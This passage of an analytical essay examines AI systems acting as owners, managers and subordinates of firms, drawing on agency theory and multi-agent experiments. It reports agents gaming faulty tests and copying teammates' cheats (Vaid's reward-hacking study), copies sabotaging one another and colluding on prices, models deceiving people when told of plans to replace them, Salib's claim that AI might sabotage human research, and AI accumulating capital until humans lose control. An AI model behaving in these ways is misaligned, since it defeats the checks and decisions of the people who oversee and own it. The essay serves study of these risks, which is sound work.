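Copying removes differences in information only for a moment. A day later, the copy that runs a mine knows about a cracked shaft and the owner does not. The copy will report it honestly, but an owner of ten thousand firms will receive ten thousand reports, and any copies it makes to read them will form another layer. In Williamson's model, copying would bring β closer to 1, but not all the way to 1.

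However, an owner loses much less by being uninformed when the operator shares its goals. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed owner who accepts the manager's proposal loses only to the extent that their goals differ. The owner of the mine can let the copy there decide about the shaft and lose nothing by knowing less than the copy does. It does lose when a decision depends on facts scattered among several firms, such as when two of its companies are about to bid against each other for the same land.

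Mistakes may do more harm in a firm of copies than in a firm of people. Suppose ten thousand managers each have a 1 percent chance of misjudging a new kind of contract. If their mistakes are independent, about a hundred will sign a bad one. If they are identical copies that read the contract in the same way, there is a 99 percent chance that none will sign and a 1 percent chance that all ten thousand will. The average loss is the same, but the copies are far more likely to lose enough at once to ruin the owner. They are also poor at checking one another, because a copy tends to miss whatever the first one missed. Using several different models would help, but it would bring back differences in goals between managers.

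Copies of an AI could slowly diverge through further training, or just through the notes and instructions that each one accumulates. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected the same of copied software that imitates particular human brains. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance each month of acquiring a goal the owner would object to. After five years, about 4,500 of ten thousand copies would have acquired one. If the owner replaced every copy with a fresh one each month, only about 100 would have such a goal at the end of any month, but the firm would also lose what the copies had learned about their mines and customers.

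Patel's merging is meant to avoid this choice. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise suggests that one AI could pass a new skill to another by sharing the relevant weights, "like copying a file". A commenter there doubts that this will still work once AI systems learn continually on the job. That seems reasonable, because a change that works in one model may not work in another whose weights have changed differently. Merging could also spread a bad goal from one copy to the centre and then to all the others.

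### Goals that refer to oneself

The exception is an AI whose goals refer to itself. If an AI wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, its copy wants the same thing, and neither cares which of them runs the factory. But if the AI's goal is "that I hold the assets", its copy has the same goal in words but wants the assets for itself. Sending that copy to run a mine would put a rival in charge of the mine.

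Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems are likely to have self-referring goals by default. Trainers have to reward a system for the paperclips it makes itself, because it would learn little if they rewarded it whenever anyone made one. The system may therefore learn to care about its own output in particular.

It is hard to say how an AI would understand "I" in such a goal. Developers often run many instances of a model at once during training and use all their results to adjust one set of weights. A model trained this way might take "I" to mean the running program, every program with the same weights, or the whole family of models. If "I" meant every program with the same weights, copies would cooperate until their weights began to differ. An owner would need to know which meaning its copies had learned before giving them anything valuable.

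Competition might favour AI systems that don't put themselves first. Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson understands Shulman to argue, in part, that shared values make coordination easier and are easy to put into practice. That may be true of a new group, but keeping values the same while the members learn different jobs would probably be harder.

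### Larger firms or smaller ones

Economists disagree about how AI will change the size of firms. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They think AI weakens Hayek's argument against central planning in two ways. It turns knowledge that once existed only in people's heads into data that headquarters can own and copy, and it lets headquarters process far more data at once.

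Their model builds on Grossman and Hart's theory, in which local managers work harder if they own their own assets. Headquarters can make the assets more valuable by coordinating them, but only those it has the capacity to study. Suppose there are *N* managers with one asset each, and headquarters can study *K* of the assets. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to do better when

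λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafés with an α of 0.2, if headquarters can study only 10 cafés, coordination has to make effort 12 times as valuable before this condition holds. The factor falls to 2.4 if headquarters can study 50 cafés, and to 1.2 if it can study all 100. This assumes that headquarters can own what the managers know. If their knowledge stays in their heads, then in the model, it is always better to leave the cafés to them.

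In the model, the only reason for local managers to own assets is that ownership makes them try harder. Copies of one AI that shared headquarters' goals would presumably try equally hard whoever owned the cafés, so that reason would no longer apply.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see reasons to keep some decisions local even if machines make every decision. A rover on Mars, for example, cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Contracts between machines would leave gaps, so local agents might need some residual control rights. Laws may also require a human to make certain decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

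Most of their evidence comes from older technology. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. Computers probably contributed to this shift, but large chains also gained from cheap imports and bargaining power with suppliers. The figures also describe firms with human managers, so they provide little evidence about firms staffed by copies of one AI.

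Klein and Wieczorek accept half of this prediction. They think AI will improve control inside hierarchies, and so allow larger firms where knowledge is stable, as in logistics, manufacturing and routine transactions. They expect firms to shrink in medicine, law and software, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. If keeping up with tax law costs $1 million a year, a specialist with 200 clients can cover that by charging each of them $5,000, while a company that does the work itself pays the full million.

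An AI that owned 200 companies could divide the bill among them in the same way, so this advantage of specialists matters less the more an owner already has. Klein and Wieczorek also argue that office politics and people's careers make companies slow to replace failing internal teams, and copies would have no careers to protect. But an owner with only one tax department would find it hard to tell whether the department was any good, even if it consisted entirely of loyal copies, whereas customers can compare rival specialists. Neither forecast has had a proper test yet. One test would be whether firms grow in logistics and shrink in legal services as both industries adopt more AI.

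### Would an AI risk building abler subordinates?

A firm of copies can do only what many instances of the original can do together. An AI that wanted subordinates more capable than itself would have to train or redesign them, and it might then face the same problem people face with AI. Salib argues that this would make a capable AI reluctant to improve itself or build a successor. People fear advanced AI because ability does not guarantee good goals, because of instrumental convergence, and because nobody can reliably give a system the goals they intend. These reasons apply equally when an AI builds the system.

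His example is an AI whose makers rewarded it for producing paperclips, and which learned to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor would earn more reward, but it would use up metal that the first AI wanted to bend.

AI systems have learned the wrong goal in real experiments too. Salib cites a system that earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training, chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers put the system in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

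Salib thinks an AI would find it easier to recognise this danger than to improve itself, and easier to improve itself than to make sure the result shared its goals. He therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly human ability until somebody solved the problem of alignment, at least if the decision were up to the AI systems.

One reply is that an AI can gain a lot of power without redesigning anything. It can run more copies, delete each one when its task is done, buy faster computers, or train narrow tools that have no plans of their own. Salib agrees that better hardware would be relatively safe, though he warns that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. He is more doubtful about copies, because each copy may have goals that refer to itself and because large groups often behave in ways that no member intended. But he concedes that millions of human-level systems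 working together might amount to a superintelligence. If so, an AI could become very powerful without the redesign he thinks it would fear.

Another reply is that an AI with simple goals could check its successors more easily than people can. A system that wants only paperclips can count them, while people cannot list everything they care about. Salib considers and rejects a similar idea, that an AI could copy its programmed objective straight into a successor. The AI may not actually pursue that objective, and its real goals may be spread across billions of weights that it cannot read any better than people can. Simple goals would help an AI that knew what its goals were, but a successor that wanted something else could still produce plenty of paperclips for as long as the first AI could switch it off.

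Competition could also push an AI to build subordinates more capable than itself, since it might otherwise lose its markets to a rival that did. Salib thinks AI systems could escape such an arms race more easily than countries can, since they might inspect one another's code and there might at first be very few of them. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building their replacements. But an AI's reluctance matters only if it can refuse. Companies already use AI systems to help develop the next ones, and they don't need the systems' consent.

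### Handing decisions to an abler but imperfect agent

An AI that did build a more capable subordinate would have to decide how much to delegate to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice for people who delegate to AI, and the same reasoning applies to an AI that delegates. The paper considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its goals match the owner's, and what options are open to it, which the paper calls its reach.

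In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own she always opens it. She could instead let Bob decide. Bob learns one of the two values that the box does not contain, so he is better informed. But his goals differ from hers. With equal probability, an opened box is worth either 4 more to him than to her or 3 less. Working through the cases gives these averages for Alice, with a version of Bob who shares her goals added for comparison:

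| Who decides | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, if he shared Alice's goals | 2.33 |
| Bob, with his own goals | 1.92 |

If Alice lets Bob decide, she gains 0.33 from his information but loses 0.42 because his goals differ from hers, so she should decide for herself. If his goals were slightly closer to hers, or his information slightly better, she should let him decide.

Access to more options can make up for larger differences between Alice and Bob. In another example, Alice can open only three boxes. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth nothing on average, and one would lose her money, so she leaves it shut. If each is equally likely to come up, she gains an average of 0.67 a box. Bob chooses as she would, but he can also open two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.9. Alice does better by hiring him as long as he charges less than 1.23 a box, although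 she would rather he charged nothing. Herrmann and colleagues point out that she could gain even from a Bob who wanted to harm her, if the worst option available to him was better for her than the best option available to her.

These are decisions about particular kinds of problem. Leaving every possible decision to an agent requires a stricter condition. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an owner willing to do this would have to end up agreeing with the agent's preferences once the owner learned what the agent believed and wanted. Very few pairs of agents are likely to meet that condition, and an AI and its redesigned successor might well not.

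An AI could therefore reasonably let a more capable subordinate run a steelworks even if their goals differed somewhat. It would have much less reason to let that subordinate decide who else to hire, which assets to buy, or whether the AI could ever take the steelworks back. To keep those decisions, the AI would have to keep the residual control rights and some way to enforce them.

Even the narrower arrangement is riskier than the examples suggest. In them, Alice knows which boxes Bob can open, but the owner of a steelworks may not know everything an abler subordinate could do with it. Herrmann and colleagues also warn that greater reach can give an agent much worse options. They suggest that owners could learn whom to trust by delegating repeatedly and watching the results, but this works best when the stakes are low. Running a small workshop well for a year is only weak evidence of what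 a subordinate would do with ten thousand firms.

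## Experiments in which AI agents delegate to other AI agents

Most predictions about firms of AI copies rest on theory or on evidence from human-run firms. Some direct evidence now exists because companies and researchers have begun to put AI agents in charge of other AI agents on jobs such as running a small shop or writing a program.

### An AI chief executive in an office shop

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, had a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that a single agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the shop for about the first month. According to a second *Project Vend* report, published that December, Claudius lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

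Anthropic then gave Claudius newer models and better tools, and made another AI agent, called Seymour Cash, its chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it in a chat channel. Cash announced rules that required its approval for every financial decision and prices that left a margin of at least 50 percent. Anthropic hoped, among other things, that Cash would end the discounts and free items of the first phase.

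Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and granted about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both can cost a shop more than discounts do. On a $4 drink that cost the shop $2, a 25 percent discount still leaves a profit of $1, while a full refund leaves a loss of $2.

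The shop still started to make money, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Cash, and gives more credit to procedures and tools. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, and its records showed what it had paid for each item. Employees had also grown tired of haggling. Because these changes happened at around the same time and Anthropic had no similar shop without a chief executive for comparison, Cash's effect on profit is unknown.

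Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks explains why they had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed months earlier, both agents were ready to agree. Another employee had to point out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their instructions. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, was more useful because its separate job left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

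Claudius could also be mistaken about who its boss was. During a vote on the chief executive's name, employees persuaded it that a colleague named Mihir had won the job, and Claudius announced his election. Anthropic's staff had to reinstate Cash, which was easy because they controlled the system that ran both agents. The owners of Arm China, by contrast, had to wait almost two years for an official to do the equivalent.

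### Shops and cafés with a lead agent

Andon Labs has since moved on to whole shops and cafés. In each one, a lead agent acts as chief executive, and subordinate agents handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. People still do the physical work, and at Andon Market in San Francisco their legal employer is Andon Labs.

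None of Andon Labs' agents had made a meaningful profit by August 2025, even with regular help from staff, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). By June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run a vending machine much better than AI. He said at a Fortune conference that the agents did better the simpler the business was. Lichtenberg gives no profit figures for the shops and cafés. According to *When an AI agent opens a new store*, which draws on early news reports, Andon Market had taken in only $2,000 at the time.

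Willison (2026) quotes an account by Andon Labs of an AI agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Hayek would have expected mistakes like these from a distant planner. The baristas knew there was no stove, but the agent found out only after it had ordered the eggs.

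An agent can also have more tasks than it can keep track of. Before the Fortune conference, about 25 of the magazine's journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy things for attendees. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then bought everything in a rush the night before. Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred at once. An overloaded manager would normally hire help, and an AI can similarly try dividing its work among several agents.

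### Coordinators, peers and agents working alone

Dividing work among agents improves results on some tasks and makes them much worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and took tasks from six standard tests, including financial analysis, web research, programming and planning. They tried 260 combinations of model, task and team design, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and total computing budget.

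They tried four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and the system simply joined their answers together. Peers discussed the task in rounds until they reached a consensus. In a centralised team, a coordinator handed out the work and checked the results. A hybrid team had a coordinator and also let the other agents talk among themselves. The averages across all six tests were as follows, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response:

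| Design | Tasks completed | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, adding a coordinator almost quadrupled the number of turns but did not increase the number of tasks completed. Results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, single agents succeeded 35 percent of the time and centralised teams 63 percent, because one agent could read the news while another went through company filings. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, single agents succeeded 57 percent of the time, centralised teams 28 percent and independent agents 17 percent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a team assigned separate agents to find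 the recipe and check the materials, and used its budget on messages.

An AI that owned ten thousand unrelated firms would mostly have the first kind of work, which favors the reply. If the firms supplied one another, so that a delay at the mine stopped the steelworks and then the shipyard, running them would be more like the planning test.

Teams whose agents checked one another's work made about 23 percent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made about 5 percent more. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 under a coordinator. These factors estimate how much extra work the errors caused, not how many more tasks failed. Independent agents failed at 63 percent of tasks and single agents at 53 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. Once the researchers allowed for other features of the teams, the error factors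 did not significantly predict success.

The amount of coordination rose faster than the size of the team. If *n* is the number of agents, the number of turns came to roughly

2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

By this formula, three agents need about 24 turns and six need about 69 (an extrapolation), so doubling the team nearly triples the turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit when teams of agents built applications. The text each agent had to process decreased as teams grew to about eight members, then increased. This measures cost, however, and a rich AI might pay more for a better application.

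Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. If this holds generally, teams should become less useful as models improve. The evidence is fairly weak, because the effect is no longer statistically clear under a stricter method that treats results from the same test as related. The fixed budget also puts teams at a disadvantage, since each member gets less computing time than a single agent would.

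One of their smaller experiments bears on whether an AI could supervise subordinates more capable than itself. On the web research test, teams with a weak coordinator and strong subordinates did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak subordinates, whichever company's models they used. With Anthropic's models, teams of strong subordinates scored 42 percent under a weak coordinator and 32 percent under a strong one. The tasks were short and had definite answers, so a coordinator had few chances to misjudge what its subordinates were doing.

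These results may soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that most agent teams at the time relied on elaborate instructions, and predicts that developers will train future agents for teamwork.

### Teams made of one model

By August 2026, some newer models worked together better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that spent twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game, with each team running on a single version of Claude. With two older models, the share of proposed changes that were accepted into the program fell steeply as the team grew. Agents running on two newer models avoided this problem by rarely editing one another's files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the latest model tested, shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.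 In some teams, Anthropic appointed one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and all the games were bad.

Teams did better when their members didn't depend on each other's work. Anthropic asked 45 agents to search 15 software projects for security flaws and share what they learned on a forum. The agents built tools, began to specialise, and found 266 flaws, while agents working separately in assigned places found 21. But the team used four times as much computing and searched more widely. Where both had searched, they used about the same amount of computing per flaw found.

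Another experiment tested how well copies share what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and each fact that would have corrected this was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of the best model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 percent. Dai expected copies to answer one another honestly. The copies in these groups may well have done so, but that didn't help when nobody asked the right question or when the group had already made up its mind.

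Copies of an AI also tend to do the same thing at the same time. In one trial, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their part of the project. In another, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. If ten thousand copies each ran a company, they might all try to buy the same scarce fuel on the same morning.

An AI that bought what it needed from other AI systems could also find that its suppliers don't compete on price. Anthropic set up markets in which three to eight agents sold the same goods, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they still matched one another's prices to the penny. Apple keeps its suppliers' prices down by asking for a second quotation, but this would be much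 less effective if both suppliers used agents like these.

### How cheating spread

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions recorded beforehand, on 20,111 agents using six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems that each included one faulty test no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they could not complete, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it.

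When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence, which told the teams that the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members that didn't receive it cheated in 4 of 68. Once agents saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent of them cheated.

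Agents copied cheats even when the cheats had been caught. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record then cheated too. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early, before the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 percent when it showed that it had.

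Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Each network included one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. Among the remaining agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three more rounds if the honest agents kept quiet, but only to 12 percent if they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the amount of cheating depends heavily on the task.

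All the agents in these networks and in the first 14 experiments ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. They had the same weights and rules, but whether they cheated depended heavily on what they had just read. This weakens the argument from copies, because copies that start with the same goals may behave differently as soon as they see different things. Vaid did not test networks of mixed models, so the experiments can't show whether cheating spreads faster among copies than among agents running different models.

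Models reacted very differently to a teammate's accepted cheat. When agents could see one such cheat, 96 percent of those on gpt-5.6-luna cheated, compared with 58 percent on a related model, gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. An owner who chose one model for all its companies might therefore not know the model's weaknesses in advance.

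Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only their predecessor's notes cheated 39 percent of the time. An owner might therefore be able to remove most of a bad habit by replacing copies regularly, while keeping the old copies' notes. However, the notes of a copy that had run a mine for a year would be much longer and could carry more of its habits.

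The exact percentages probably won't carry over to other work, because every problem had a test that honest agents could not pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

### Do software agents have agency costs?

Jensen and Meckling's agency costs arise because an operator wants something that the owner doesn't. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the same theory fits an AI supervisor and its AI subordinates, provided that the subordinates know things the supervisor doesn't and have different goals from the supervisor's.

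The first condition is easy to meet. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so a supervisor can't read everything its subordinates have read. It can't predict what a subordinate will do by inspecting the subordinate's weights, and a subordinate's explanation of a decision may leave out what led to it. The supervisor may therefore choose the wrong subordinate, which economists call adverse selection, or fail to notice what a subordinate does after taking the job, which they call moral hazard. As evidence for the second condition, Rauba and colleagues cite tests in which models deceived people or worked against them, for example when the models learned of plans to replace them.

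Economists often deal with moral hazard by changing the rewards. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, an employer can't see whether a miner is working hard. A gold find is worth $2,000 and a failed search $500, and hard work raises the chance of a find from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the employer can expect $1,000 before paying the wage. If a $100 bonus for finding gold is enough to make hard work worthwhile for the miner, that amount rises to about $1,433 after the bonus is paid.

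It is unclear what would serve as a bonus for a software agent. *Governing AI Agents* warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, faster and on a larger scale than any employee could.

A sceptic could go further and object that software agents have no interests of their own, such as a better office or an easier week. On this view, an AI subordinate that lets its owner down either had incomplete instructions or made a mistake, so the owner needs better instructions and better checking, not bonuses. Several of the experiments fit this view. The agent at the Stockholm café gained nothing from 120 eggs. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems in its shop arose because the models were trained to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. The groups that overlooked decisive facts also had nothing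 to gain by it.

Even open conflict can arise from instructions alone. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work. With the two oldest models, most fights ended with one copy shutting out the others or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. None of the copies had a private reason to prefer its assigned language. An owner of many companies could easily cause a similar fight by accident, by telling its mine to raise prices and its steelworks to cut the cost of ore.

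Vaid's results are harder to explain by incomplete instructions or error. The instructions explicitly forbade the cheat, and an agent doesn't write code to defeat a test by accident. The agents also responded to rewards and penalties somewhat as employees would: the promise of acceptance made cheating more common, and news of an audit made it less common. But an agent may have taken acceptance as a sign of what the people in charge really wanted. Agents often gave this as their reason for copying a cheat, although such explanations aren't always reliable.

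An owner loses the same amount whether a subordinate has interests of its own or only habits from its training, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If the agents had merely misunderstood what their principals wanted, a clearer explanation should have stopped the cheating. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86 to 44 percent in one older model, but only from 95 to 81 percent in gpt-5.6-luna, so misunderstanding is at best part of the explanation. If a subordinate had goals of its own, clearer instructions would help even less, and the owner would need checks that worked without the subordinate's cooperation.

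Most of the losses in these experiments look like mistakes, poor communication or habits from training. But none of the subordinate agents controlled anything as valuable as a steelworks, and no experiment tested whether a subordinate would give back what it controlled.

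## People as owners of an economy that AI runs

People own the AI agents that now run small shops and write programs. If AI systems eventually did nearly all work, people could perhaps live as shareholders, owning the mines, factories and data centres while AI ran them. This reverses the roles in the reply, where an AI is the owner, but it raises the same question of whether an owner who doesn't manage can stay rich and keep a say in what happens. No such economy exists yet, so the evidence comes from models, history and argument.

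### Why capital might matter more

As long as machines need workers, wages limit how much richer the owners of machines can become than everyone else. Trammell and Patel give the example of hammers in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as capital accumulates, each extra unit earns less and labour becomes more valuable. Robots that could do all the work would remove this limit, and capital's share of income, historically between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, would approach 100 percent. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition or to their heirs, especially those who saved most and invested best.

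Money might also buy more than it does today. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that rich people now struggle to hire the most talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often attached to their own projects. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but fell far behind. If an AI system were as good as the best engineer, anyone who could pay for the computers to run it could have a copy. Owners would then find good operators much more easily than Berkshire Hathaway does.

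The same essay predicts that people who own little would fare badly, because they would lose the leverage that their work gives them and governments would lose a reason to look after them. Its prediction that capital would keep some people powerful is therefore narrower than a claim that ownership would protect people in general.

Even the narrower claim depends on the assumptions that people will remain the main owners and that others will respect their property. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but thinks these two are unlikely to hold. He expects that if AI systems could own capital, those that invested for themselves would earn the best returns. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the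 sea. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* likewise argues that property depends on whoever has the power to enforce it.

AI systems might have their own reasons to respect human shares, at least if the law let them own property too. Guive Assadi, who works for an AI company, offers an analogy in an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars. He argues that they don't because everyone would then worry about being next. Filan objects that AI systems could take property only from those who no longer produce anything. Assadi answers that older AI systems will eventually become obsolete too and will want to keep their savings. That motive gives human owners some protection if AI systems expect newer models to replace them, but much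 less if they expect upgrades to keep them useful.

### The landed aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks people would lose their dominant position even if everyone respected their property. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, he compares people to the landowning aristocracy before the industrial revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed enormous investment. Yet within one or two centuries they became a minor force in most industrial countries.

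One of his reasons is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories and railways earned more than farmland and could expand much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook families with vast estates. Aristocrats who sold land to buy shares in every new industry, as an index fund might, would still have missed much of the growth, because it came from young firms that paid for their expansion out of profits and didn't need outside investors. Ordinary investors today can't buy into many young firms either. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

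Landowners also had trouble charging for opportunities they didn't understand. A landlord knew roughly what a wheat field would yield and could set a rent that took nearly all the surplus, but he couldn't tell what a cotton mill would earn. Suppose a mill would bring in £500 a year before rent and competing landlords let similar plots for £50. The industrialist keeps £450 and can soon build another mill. Millidge expects AI systems to build up their own capital from similar gains.

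His last reason is that shareholders know far less about a company than its managers do, and would know even less about a company run by AI. People might therefore lose practical control long before they lost most of the shares. Millidge thinks people with capital could still become much richer than they are now while their share of the economy shrank towards zero, and notes that the descendants of many aristocrats live more comfortably than their ancestors did.

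Millidge cites no sources for his history, and it is weaker than he makes it sound. W. D. Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* (1981) that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest men until about 1880, a century after industrialisation began. Cheap grain from America then reduced their rents, and from 1894 heavier death duties took a growing part of their estates. The cheap grain fits Millidge's account because it arrived on new railways and steamships. The death duties were a political defeat, and people would suffer an equivalent one only if they had already lost control of their legislatures.

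The comparison also leaves out how easily AI can be copied. Millidge himself notes that industrialists did well partly because few people had their skills, while many landowners had land to rent out. Copying would reverse this by making those skills common. If a thousand equally good AI systems could run a factory, its owner could hire whichever asked for the least pay, much as Apple does with its assemblers.

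Moreover, industrialists wanted to be rich and could legally keep what they earned. AI systems currently can't legally own anything, and their developers try to make them serve users. If 90 percent of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching the aristocrats who held 90 percent of the capital, those aristocrats would probably have kept most of their position. So the analogy holds only for AI operators that work partly for themselves and can keep some of the proceeds.

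### How a leak shrinks the owners' share

Millidge argues that owners can keep their dominance only by capturing all new value. If even 1 percent goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the owners' losses compound. This is true in the long run, but the size of the newcomers' share determines whether owners ever actually lose their dominance.

Suppose that people start with all the capital and that capital earns 10 percent a year. AI operators keep 30 percent of the income from people's capital and all the income from their own. Everyone reinvests everything. Total capital then grows by 10 percent a year and people's capital by 7 percent, so after *t* years people's share is

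(1.07/1.10)^*t*.

If people's capital is worth 100 at the start, the results are:

| Years | People's capital | Operators' capital | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 197 | 63 | 76% |
| 30 | 761 | 984 | 44% |
| 50 | 2,946 | 8,793 | 25% |

People get richer every year and end up with 29 times their starting wealth. But the operators overtake them after about 25 years and own three quarters of everything after 50. If people also spent 2 percent of their wealth each year, their share would fall to about 35 percent after 30 years and 15 percent after 50.

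The decline depends on how much the economy grows, however long that takes. If *G* is the factor by which total capital has grown and θ is the fraction of people's income that the operators keep, people's share is roughly

*G*^(−θ).

After total capital grows a thousandfold, a 30 percent leak leaves people with about 13 percent of it, while a 1 percent leak leaves them with 93 percent. A 1 percent leak would reduce their share to half only if total capital grew by a factor of about 10³⁰, which is probably more than physical limits allow. Norway's oil fund spends about 0.6 percent of its average return on management. That figure understates what operators take, because executives' pay and anything insiders divert come out of company profits before the fund receives its share.

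People's share of the economy can also shrink without any of their wealth passing to AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI respects human property, and people and AI systems accumulate capital in parallel. The human economy's share still gradually vanishes, because the AI economy grows faster.

Both results require AI systems to own capital, or at least to control it as if they owned it. If the law assigned everything an AI operator kept to the company that owned the operator, people as a group would still own 100 percent. The 30 percent would then go to the shareholders of AI companies, and the problem would be inequality among people.

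### Whether abler operators take more

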